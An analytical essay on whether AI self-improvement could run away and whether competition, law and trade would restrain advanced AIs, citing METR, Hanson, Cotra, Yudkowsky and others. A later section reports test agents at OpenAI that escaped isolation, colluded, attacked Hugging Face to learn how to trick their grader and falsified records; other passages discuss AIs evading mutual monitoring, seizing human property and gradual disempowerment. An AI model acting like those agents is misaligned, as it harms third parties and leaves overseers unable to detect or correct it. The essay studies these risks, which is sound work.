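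A fast start does not guarantee that AI research will keep speeding up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback loop with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with how fast research gets harder. Above 1, improvements amplify each other. More productive research can speed up progress without changing this number, so a company could make progress twice as fast and still be in a loop that was slowing down. For example, if the first doubling took six months and *k* − *b* were −0.3, the next two would take 7.4 and 9.1 months.

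Past research gives some idea of the ratio of *k* to *b*. If progress has been steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. So an explosion is possible if software quality has grown faster than research effort, according to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. The article adds the complication that some research has to be done in sequence. A thousand AIs can read a thousand papers in parallel, but an experiment that depends on the result of another can't start until the first is finished.

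Computer chips show why "ideas are getting harder to find" doesn't rule out an explosion. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort had therefore doubled a little over four times, while density doubled about 20 times in four decades, so the ratio of *k* to *b* is nearly 5. If chips had been able to do their own research, this simple model would have predicted an explosion.

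Garicano and Imas estimated in November 2026 that ideas are getting harder to find in AI too. This implies that *b* is greater than zero, but the loop slows down only if *b* is greater than *k*.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the usual account of research in general. They found that American companies get more patents per unit of research than they used to, but the growth associated with each patent has fallen. This makes little difference to the loop, because *b* covers both ideas becoming rarer and each idea adding less.

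### Experiments need computers

In the simple equation, researchers are the only input to research. But AI companies also need computing power to test their ideas. By one estimate, 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and the rest went into final training runs.

Suppose that effort depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that *R* is the square root of their product. If a company can't get more computers, doubling its AI researchers raises effort by only 41%, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*k*/2 − *b*). If *k* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, each doubling comes faster than the last when the company has enough computers, but takes the same 12 months when the number of computers is fixed. If *k* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.6, *k* − *b* is still 0.3, but progress now slows down when computing power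 is fixed.

The square root implies an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If the true elasticity is lower, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, because they are all waiting for the same computers, and progress slows whatever *k* is. If the elasticity is higher, enough labour can make up for missing experiments and the loop can still explode. Both seem possible. A cleverer researcher can design one experiment that answers three questions, but some ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one, so researchers still have to test ideas at full size.

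In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour and computing power can replace each other, using changes in their relative prices at AI companies. They got opposite results from two economic models. The results depend on whether experiments have to get bigger as the leading AI models do, which nobody outside the companies knows.

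Better software may also need bigger training runs before it helps much. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that new methods for the main stage of training improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. If that pattern is unavoidable, an AI that invented brilliant methods would still have to wait for computers large enough to use them. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected ever larger computers. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more of it.

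In practice, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and an AI company with a better model can earn or raise the money to buy more of them. This creates a second feedback loop through the economy, but it is slower because it requires building data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Data could be another weak link. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why mathematics and programming are the easiest subjects for a self-improving AI. A model can write a million problems, keep those whose answers a computer can check, and train its successor on them. Nobody can check a business strategy or a friendship that way. AI might therefore become superhuman at improving its own software but still lack the data to get much better at managing people.

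Even within AI research, some jobs are easier for AIs than others. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Tom Cunningham of METR and Manish Shetty compare improvements to apples on a tree. An AI agent can cheaply try thousands of ways of wording instructions to a model, so it soon finds the improvements available there. The main stage of training is harder to improve, because learning whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. If training has two essential parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves. Progress looks very fast while the cost is falling, then stops until AI can improve the other part too.

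### Estimates of the loop's strength

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) used published figures to estimate whether the loop was strong enough to sustain itself. The estimate is the product of three numbers, which must be greater than 1 for the loop to sustain itself.

The return to research is the ratio of *k* to *b*. They set it at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort that goes into improving them had both been roughly tripling each year. They then estimated that doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. There is almost no direct evidence of how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so they calculated how much it would have to add for AI research to run away. They found that each point on the index would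 have to add about 15% more research effort.

They then compared this with what Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff said that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% needed, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself.

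The fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, it would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools if each employee could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The article considers this very unlikely. Technical workers whom METR (2026) surveyed said AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, and METR saw reasons to doubt even that. Over the same 16 points, that would be a gain of only 2% to 4% a point, and the loop would have to be roughly three and a half to seven times stronger to run away.

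Other evidence gives more support to a strong loop. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents must have more than doubled how much a researcher gets done, assuming the code is at least as concise and as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

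The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and his co-authors list another estimate, in which algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate and with the same research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. But OpenAI says the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If this means research effort has been growing much faster than assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

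In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are right to be cautious because the strength of the loop isn't fixed. An early language model that could barely finish a paragraph added nothing to AI research, however much it improved on the model before it. The gain to research from each point of improvement has been rising, and it may keep rising as AIs take over more of the work.

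Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In an essay on the economist Noah Smith's blog, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve far faster than other technologies and thinks it will become superhuman wherever a computer can check the answers. But he doubts that this will lead to general superintelligence without a major new idea.

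Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He contrasts this with benchmarks, which would suggest that one of the company's models could do tasks of about four hours with 80% reliability. He also points out that in Anthropic's records, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

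This is good evidence that AI can't yet run a laboratory, but weaker evidence about how much it speeds up the people who do. A researcher who has to correct an assistant every 15 minutes may still get twice as much done, and an assistant can strengthen the feedback loop long before it can replace anyone.

### Inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic directly measured how fast the models were improving. It estimated that progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (range 1.5 to 2.8) as it was between March 2024 and October 2025.

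Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. If so, all other causes together would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times the old rate. In its summary, METR was more cautious, saying that other causes probably played a large part at the beginning of the period, in late 2025. Staff told the evaluators that AI mostly worked as an assistant, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more by itself.

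METR's overall judgement has a wider range than its statistical estimate. It wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on everything else. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. But the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index had sometimes understated the models' real-world effects.

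The evaluators saw no major shortage of algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within 12 months, which is directly relevant to the argument about fixed computing power. But they changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they learned more, and they weren't confident in their final view.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

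Salvaggio is suspicious of the timing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and he describes METR as having close ties to the industry. Investors might well pay more for a company whose product improves itself. But according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. It has also criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, it said that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. If Anthropic were exaggerating its progress to impress investors, one would expect the report to overstate the acceleration.

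An acceleration of this size would have surprised most forecasters. In a 2025 study, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with good track records 8%, that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029. The 1.9-fold acceleration is smaller and uses a different measure, but it came three years before that deadline.

### From twice as fast to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks a doubling is a much bigger change than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from overall progress to the researchers behind it.

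AI improves through better software and bigger training runs. If each used to supply half the progress, and the runs grow no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the software speedup. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, as in the square-root example. With the same computers, doubling the rate of discovery therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She guesses that this help had reached about tenfold by October.

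In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the gain from their newest model at about twelvefold, double what they had reported a few months earlier. That is close to Cotra's tenfold figure, but the match is limited support for either number. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff answered them with little thought, and Cotra says that a gain substantially above or below tenfold is plausible.

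If AI keeps speeding up the people who improve it, the gains compound. Cotra says the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of progress that AI could plausibly have caused. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

A sceptic could use the same arithmetic to argue that the loop is weak. If ten times the labour only doubles progress, most of the extra labour is wasted. By Cotra's steps, quadrupling the old rate of progress would take about 30 to 50 times the labour, even before ideas get harder to find. But if the polls are right and AI's help doubled within a few months, two more doublings would bring it to 48. So the extrapolation depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the labour required for each further step, which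 is the comparison between *k* and *b* again.

Hanson questions the acceleration. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), he lists other explanations people have offered for it, including a one-time jump, benchmarks that companies have learned to exploit, and a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from earlier in 2026, explains why the gain from such a shift would be temporary. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold without much sacrifice, but once the share reaches half, the company can at most double it. The shift could explain some of the speed-up, although METR's comparison period already included part of the shift.

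More fundamentally, Hanson doubts that intelligence is a single general ability. If learning mathematics and programming makes an AI better at learning everything, a loop confined to those subjects could produce a general superintelligence. If every kind of work needs its own long training, the loop would produce an AI that excels only at those subjects. He thinks people are clever mainly because they have better brain hardware and inherit a large stock of particular skills, so he expects progress to stay uneven. Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding but don't expect economic growth to do the same.

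Hanson argues that even programmers haven't become much more productive with AI, because their total wages haven't noticeably risen. He says economists would predict a rise if AI made programmers far more productive. But whether total wages rise depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. Jones and Tonetti found that computing's share of American business income fell even as computing became enormously more plentiful, so programmers' total wages could stay flat despite a large gain in productivity.

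### How the estimates can disagree about one year

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Cunningham and his co-authors used public scores, and the newest model they compared was Claude Opus 4.8. METR saw models that finished training as late as October. If the acceleration came mainly from models that Anthropic was using but not selling, outsiders would see it only months later. Naam's figures on research tasks come from OpenAI and end in July.

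The two sources also measure different things. The index is based on how well a model does on tests, while OpenAI's records show how often a model finishes real work without help. Both can be accurate, since a model might improve a lot at mathematics problems but hardly at all at noticing that an experiment has gone wrong.

The most important difference is between the speed of progress and the strength of the feedback loop. Suppose the loop has a strength of 0.5, meaning that each unit of progress leads, through better AI researchers, to another half unit. The half leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and so on, for a total of two units, so progress would become twice as fast and stay at that speed. At a strength of 0.9, it would become ten times as fast. It would keep speeding up without any other help only if the strength were 1 or more.

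So METR's finding is consistent with the estimate by Cunningham and his co-authors. Their figures imply a strength of a little under 0.6, which would eventually make progress more than twice as fast without an explosion. Naam's estimate is harder to reconcile with METR's finding. If the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger to cause an explosion, its strength is only 0.1 to 0.2, which should speed up progress by no more than 25% in the long run. Either most of the acceleration was a one-time gain, as some of Hanson's explanations imply, or the loop is stronger than Naam thinks.

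One year of faster progress can't show whether the cause is a lasting loop or a one-time gain, because both can produce the same rise at first. A one-time gain would fade as companies used it up. A loop with a strength of about 0.5 would keep progress near its new speed. But that strength has been rising, and going from 0.5 to 0.9 would change the pace far more than going from 0 to 0.5 did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says full self-improvement is neither here yet nor inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects at least a year of rapid progress and no runaway. The two forecasts agree about the next few months, and almost any measurement outsiders can make for now would fit both.

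## Would competition, law and trade keep advanced AIs in check?

Faster AI research would be most dangerous if one project could keep the gains to itself. If its rivals catch up within weeks, there would be many capable AIs, which would have to deal with each other as well as with people. If the rivals fall far behind, nobody may be able to stop the leading AI or its owners. Hanson expects there to be many capable AIs, and he thinks law and trade would then protect people much as they do now.

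### Could one project pull far ahead?

In his 2023 essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson argues that foom could kill everybody only if several unlikely things happened together:

1. An AI that is trying to improve itself finds a way to do so far faster than any earlier method.
2. The method works on a very wide range of tasks and over many orders of magnitude.
3. The AI becomes an agent that pursues goals, instead of a tool that people control.
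4. Its goals change radically as it grows.
5. Its owners don't notice, although they test and monitor it heavily.

He puts the probability of all this at much less than 1%. Sudden large advances have been rare in the history of technology. Techniques that improve nearly every ability have also been rare, and so have powerful techniques that one project kept secret for long. A technique with all three properties would be rarer still.

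Hanson's more general reason, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, is that most innovation consists of many small improvements and occasional bigger ones. Progress doesn't come in large lumps in any academic field, judging by how often each paper is cited. Suppose a company makes its AI 2.7 times as good through a hundred improvements of 1% each. A rival that misses ten of them is only about 10% behind. If the whole gain had come from one big discovery, a rival that missed it would have got none of it. Small improvements also spread easily, because staff change jobs and competitors can study a product once it is on sale.

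Two of Hanson's five conditions are less demanding than they look. An AI's goals don't have to change as it grows if training already gave it the wrong ones, and companies already sell AI agents. If each condition had an independent 30% chance, the chance of all five would be about 0.24%. Raising those two to 90% brings it to about 2.2%. The first two of the five are also linked, since a much better method of AI research would probably improve many abilities at once. So Hanson's low figure depends mostly on his claims about how innovation works and how vigilant owners would be.

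Yudkowsky thinks at least one very large lump has already occurred. Human brains are larger than chimpanzee brains but similar in design, yet only humans have been to the Moon. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he argued that size alone can't explain this. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly when that improves survival or reproduction, so if a bigger brain had been enough, our ancestors should have reached human-level intelligence much sooner. He concluded that a fairly compact change in how the brain works made most of the difference, and that an AI project might find a similar one.

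Hanson credits culture instead. He argues that the ability to learn from each other set humans apart, since they had large brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they began to accumulate knowledge quickly. Some later research supports him. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* attributes human dominance mainly to the transmission of knowledge. In *The Human Advantage*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel shows that large primates already spend most of the day finding enough food for the brains they have. Limited food may therefore have kept ape brains small, which undermines Yudkowsky's claim that evolution could easily have enlarged them.

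But apes can't use a library, so some change in the brain had to make culture possible. The implications for AI are unclear. AIs have already absorbed much of what people have written, so they may already have had most of the benefit that culture gave humans. It may also mean that a small improvement in how well they use that knowledge would have large effects without the long wait that humans had.

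Christiano takes a middle position. He accepts that humans overtook other apes quickly, but he attributes this to a change in what evolution selected for. Evolution had not favoured scientific or engineering ability in chimpanzees, so large gains were available once it began to favour such ability in our ancestors. AI companies are already searching hard for useful abilities, so he expects big jumps mainly in fields that few people are working on, as powered flight was when the Wright brothers entered it.

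This rule is hard to apply in advance. Flight was a fairly crowded field in 1903 if one counts balloons and airships. If a small team built a superintelligence with an unfamiliar technique, Christiano's defenders could say that hardly anyone had been working on that technique. His position also offers less safety than Hanson's, because even the gradual change he expects is very fast.

### How long leads last

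OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for even a third as long. After GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and each leader stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI's calculations reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

This is weaker evidence for Hanson than it looks, because it partly reflects how often companies replace their own models. In Epoch AI's table of scores, eight of the 17 changes in first place were from one OpenAI model to another. Between September 2024 and June 2026, companies other than OpenAI held first place for less than six weeks in total.

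The size of the leads supports Hanson better. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, it led OpenAI's best model by 0.8 points, and each score was uncertain by about three points either way. Google's best model was about eight points behind.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, aren't far behind either. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, scored 157, a level OpenAI had passed in March. But the four-month figure may understate the gap, because OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by a similar number of points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

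The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If AI capability doubles every year, a company that is four months ahead has AIs about 26% more capable than its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes them 16 times as capable. Short leads are therefore reassuring only if progress stays close to its present speed.

Faster progress might also make leads longer. Hanson thinks the spread of innovations has usually mattered more to growth than their invention. Thousands of AI researchers inside one project could share a discovery immediately, while other companies would still have to find or steal it. Epoch's latest capability scores may be an early sign of this. According to Globaia, a group that charts global change, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, a gain of nearly 12 points over Fable 5 in five months. The usual rate since 2024 had been 14 points a year.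 But the comparison is rough because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds models, and one release can't show whether Anthropic will stay ahead.

The index also leaves out models that companies haven't released to the public. Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders couldn't independently evaluate a later model, Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic didn't release it to the public.

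These cases weaken Hanson's claim about secrecy, because a company can now have a powerful model for months before its competitors can examine it. They don't refute it, since Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, and its rivals have unreleased models too. The gap between companies could be larger or smaller than public scores suggest. So far the data count against one project pulling ahead of all the others within a week, but they don't rule out a lead of several months when a lead would be most dangerous.

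### Would AIs respect property?

Suppose no project pulls far ahead, and millions of AIs do most of the world's work for many owners. People might be unable to compete with the AIs for jobs. Hanson thinks people could still live well on what they own, as retired people do now.

Young people could in principle rob the retired, who are mostly weaker. But the young rely on the same courts and banks to protect their own savings, and they expect to be old one day. Hanson expects AIs to be in a similar position. They would borrow, sign contracts and invest with each other, and each model would soon face newer and more capable ones. If some AIs seized human property, the others would learn that the law no longer protects owners once others become more capable than them.

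People could then become richer while owning a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose all investments earn 20% a year, AIs and their companies reinvest everything, and people spend a quarter of their returns. Human wealth grows by 15% a year and doubles about every five years, but it halves relative to the AIs' wealth about every 16 years. Whether people live well depends on what they want to buy. They could afford far more machine-made goods, but land might rise in price as fast as the AIs' wealth.

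Hanson sees a danger for most people today, who own neither AIs nor much else. If AIs replaced workers suddenly, they would lose their wages before they could save. He has suggested they buy insurance that would pay out if robots took most jobs. Insurers would have to hold assets that kept their value in such a world, and courts would still have to enforce the policies.

His argument assumes that robbing one group would frighten all the others. History suggests that a legal system can exclude one group and go on protecting everyone else. In the 1830s, the United States government drove the Cherokee off their land despite their treaties and an 1832 Supreme Court ruling in their favour. White settlers didn't stop trusting their own property deeds as a result.

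Humans would start in a stronger position than the Cherokee, because they would have written the laws and own most of the computers AIs run on. AIs might also find it hard to agree on whom to exclude next. But "humans" is an unusually clear category, and an AI could support robbing them without fearing that it would become one. Hanson's case is most persuasive while AIs still need human judges, engineers and soldiers to keep the legal system working, and it weakens as AIs take over those jobs.

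### Trade that pays too little to live on

Another argument for optimism is based on comparative advantage. The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose an AI worker can write 100 reports or clean ten rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean one room. The AI gives up ten reports for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only one. If the person cleans a room in exchange for five reports, both are better off. Both could still gain from trading if the AI were at least a million times faster at both jobs, as long as its advantage was greater in one than in the other.

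The theory doesn't show that the person can earn enough to live on. An hour of the person's cleaning saves six minutes of the AI's time, so nobody will pay more for it than six minutes of AI time costs. If AI workers cost $200 an hour, the person can earn at most $20 an hour. But companies can copy AI workers, and competition should push their price down towards the cost of running them. Hanson expects this, and concludes that an AI would gain rather little from owning itself.

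If an AI worker costs $1 an hour, the person can earn at most ten cents an hour. Ten cents buys ten reports, ten times as many as the person could have written in that hour, so the person still gains from trade. But a ten-hour day brings in at most $1. If a day's food costs $5, the person can't survive on wages. Cheap AI labour would make food cheaper to produce, but farms also need land, water and energy, which the owners of AIs would want for data centres and power stations.

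| Cost of an AI worker per hour | Highest human wage per hour | Days of food from ten hours' work |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20 | 40 |
| $10 | $1 | 2 |
| $5 | 50 cents | 1 |
| $1 | 10 cents | 0.2 |

Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to argue that wages could stay high. If computing power remains scarce, companies will save it for the most valuable work. AI time might then cost $1,000 an hour, and a person could earn up to $100 for cleaning that would take an AI six minutes. His argument is valid, but the high wage would last only as long as the scarcity. Companies would have a strong reason to keep adding chips while an hour of AI time was worth much more than it cost to provide.

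The history of horses suggests that comparative advantage might not protect people from advanced AI. Tractors and lorries weren't equally superior at every task, so horses must have kept a comparative advantage in something. But the American horse population fell to less than half its peak once horses' work was worth less than the cost of keeping them. Unlike horses, people can vote and own land, but those advantages come from law and politics, and the theory of trade assumes them.

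Hanson observes that small parts of the world can rarely grow much faster than the rest for long, because they grow mostly by trading with it. He therefore expects growth to speed up across the whole world together. Shapira answers that apes didn't share in the growth of the human economy. They lost their habitat because they had nothing people needed to buy.

### Trading or taking

Yudkowsky and Soares raise the more basic objection that a superintelligence would gain more by taking what people have than by trading with them. Ricardo's theory compares trade with no trade, and assumes that neither side can rob the other.

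A person might own a plot of land that can grow $5 worth of food a day but would be worth $50 a day to an AI as a site for solar panels. If the AI rents the land for $30 a day, both gain, and the owner can buy six days' food with each day's rent. The AI keeps $20 a day after rent, but it would keep all $50 if it took the land. The owner's labour hardly affects the calculation, since at ten cents an hour it is worth about $1 a day.

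So theft is worth an extra $30 a day to the AI, and it should pay rent only if punishment, fighting and lost business would cost it more than that. Economists expect these costs to be high in a world of many armed and watchful parties. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to be close to zero for an AI that nobody can punish, or for a group of AIs that agree to share the proceeds. The two sides disagree about who would hold power, which no theory of trade can settle.

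Some optimists reply that a superintelligence could leave the Earth alone and use the rest of the solar system, giving up almost nothing. In 2024 Yudkowsky calculated that the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77, but a stranger can't expect a billionaire to hand over $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. Christiano has answered that if an AI would give up so little by sparing people, it would need only a very slight concern for them to do so, and that training on human culture might well leave it with that concern. The economic argument then depends on the technical argument about the AI's goals, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

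### When the employee is cleverer than the employer

People already manage others who know more than they do. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, and few shareholders could run the companies they own. Economists study such relationships as principal-agent problems, in which one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own and whose actions it can only partly observe.

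Suppose a worker can gain $100 by neglecting a task, and the employer catches one case of neglect in ten. The threat of dismissal deters the worker only if losing the job would cost at least $1,000. So the employer has to pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, and economists call the difference an agency rent. If the employer caught only one case in a hundred, the job would have to be worth $10,000 more than the alternatives.

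In 2019 Christiano published *What Failure Looks Like*, in which people hand more and more decisions to AIs that are good at hitting measurable targets, until nobody can correct them. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this was an extreme forecast about the agency problem, which economists had studied for decades. He knew of no finding that a principal's losses become enormous when agents are cleverer, and he expected competition between AIs to keep their rents down.

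In *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson found that the research doesn't contradict Christiano's story but is of little use in judging it. Economists rarely model agents who are far cleverer than their principals, and small changes in a model's assumptions can change its results a great deal. The models also usually assume that agents work for pay and that courts can enforce contracts, but an AI might not care about pay, and a powerful one might not be deterred by the courts.

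So Hanson is right that the literature doesn't predict disaster, but that isn't much comfort, because hardly anybody had asked the question. The example of the negligent worker suggests that an agent's cleverness matters mainly through its effect on the chance of catching the agent and the penalty afterwards. A company can threaten an AI with retraining or deletion, not just dismissal. But if the AI is clever enough to make detection very unlikely, even a severe penalty may not deter it.

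An obvious safeguard is for a company to have its AIs check each other. Two independent checkers that each catch half of all misconduct will together catch three quarters. If they are copies that overlook the same things, the second adds nothing. If the checkers help the AI they are supposed to be watching, the company may be worse off than with no checkers, because it thinks it is safe.

### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

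An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 provided some evidence about which of these to expect. The company was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on computer security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

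Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

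Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and their common aim was the modest one of tricking the automatic system that they thought would grade them. They hoped that Hugging Face held clues about how that system worked. But they organised themselves to a surprising degree. Some agents gave out assignments, others recruited volunteers, and a number risked failing their own task to get information for everyone else. Recruiters sometimes put heavy pressure on agents that had little left to lose. The agents also quarrelled and got in each other's way.

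This weakens the hope that AIs will police each other, because nobody had told the agents to cooperate and the test was designed to prevent it. The agents also tried to hide what they had done from the grading system. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the records they examined. The falsifications were all small, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they had missed better-hidden ones. Falsified records make a principal-agent problem worse because they reduce the chance of catching an agent.

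But the incident is a poor test of Hanson's world. The agents were copies of a few closely related models from one company, and most of the activity came from a single internal model. They had nothing to gain by betraying each other, because one agent's success didn't reduce another's chances. An economist would expect less solidarity if the agents had worked for rival owners, or if OpenAI had rewarded the first to report misconduct. The 1,200 were also a small share of the agents in the test, and most of them had already gone looking for a way to cheat.

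Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, two days after the main attack began. This is the kind of check between companies that Hanson relies on, but it came after the agents had got into private data. Locking them out may also have been easier than it looks, because many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped running the day before for reasons the investigators couldn't establish.

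How much the incident reveals about the future depends on how varied AIs will be. A few companies have produced all the leading models, so an economy with a billion AI workers might contain only three or four kinds. Two AIs from the same company could work for competing banks and still have more in common with each other than with either bank's owners. If so, there would be far fewer independent parties to restrain each other than there are AIs. Researchers could test this by giving agents from different companies conflicting goals, a chance to collude and a reward for reporting it.

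### Losing control without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition might remove people from control even if AIs obeyed their owners and never colluded. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture survives only if people pass it on. As AIs take over these roles, that dependence weakens, and nothing else guarantees that institutions will keep serving human interests.

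Two competing delivery companies might both use AI to make decisions. In the first, a manager reviews the AI's decisions every evening. The second lets its AI act at once, and its costs are 5% lower. Customers choose the cheaper company, so the first has to drop the review or close. None of the AIs has disobeyed anybody, and each customer and manager has made a sensible choice. After twenty years, hardly anyone knows how deliveries work or could take over if something went wrong.

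Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class such dangers as systemic risks, which arise from how AI fits into society rather than from any one system's bad behaviour. Responsibility is spread over so many people that the usual ways of holding someone to account don't work. The risks include enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they once did themselves, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Races between companies or countries make all of these risks more likely.

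The same process could weaken governments' concern for their citizens. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated. Some states funded by oil have been able to neglect their citizens, whose work and taxes they don't need. If AIs produced nearly all of a country's income, its government would be in a similar position. Several dictatorships have also ended because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, a risk that a government with an army of obedient machines wouldn't face.

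Kulveit and his co-authors argue that losses in one area would lead to losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and governments that no longer need taxpayers would have less reason to resist. Media made by AIs for profit could then persuade people that all this was normal.

An economist can object that people have stopped harmful competition before. In the nineteenth century, a mill owner who refused to employ children would have lost business to one who did. Laws that bound every mill solved the problem, and the mills stayed profitable. A country could similarly require every company to have humans review important decisions, so that none would lose business to a rival that skipped the review. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and still treats its citizens well, which shows that dependence on their labour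 isn't the only reason a government does so. Obedient AIs might also help by warning their owners of what was happening and working out agreements that people had been too busy or distrustful to reach.

These remedies are weakest between countries. No government can pass laws for its rivals, and an army that waits for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't. The remedies also have to come early, because people who are no longer needed for work or war would have to rely on rights they had already secured. Norway had well-established democratic institutions before it found oil, and factory laws passed partly because workers could strike and eventually vote.

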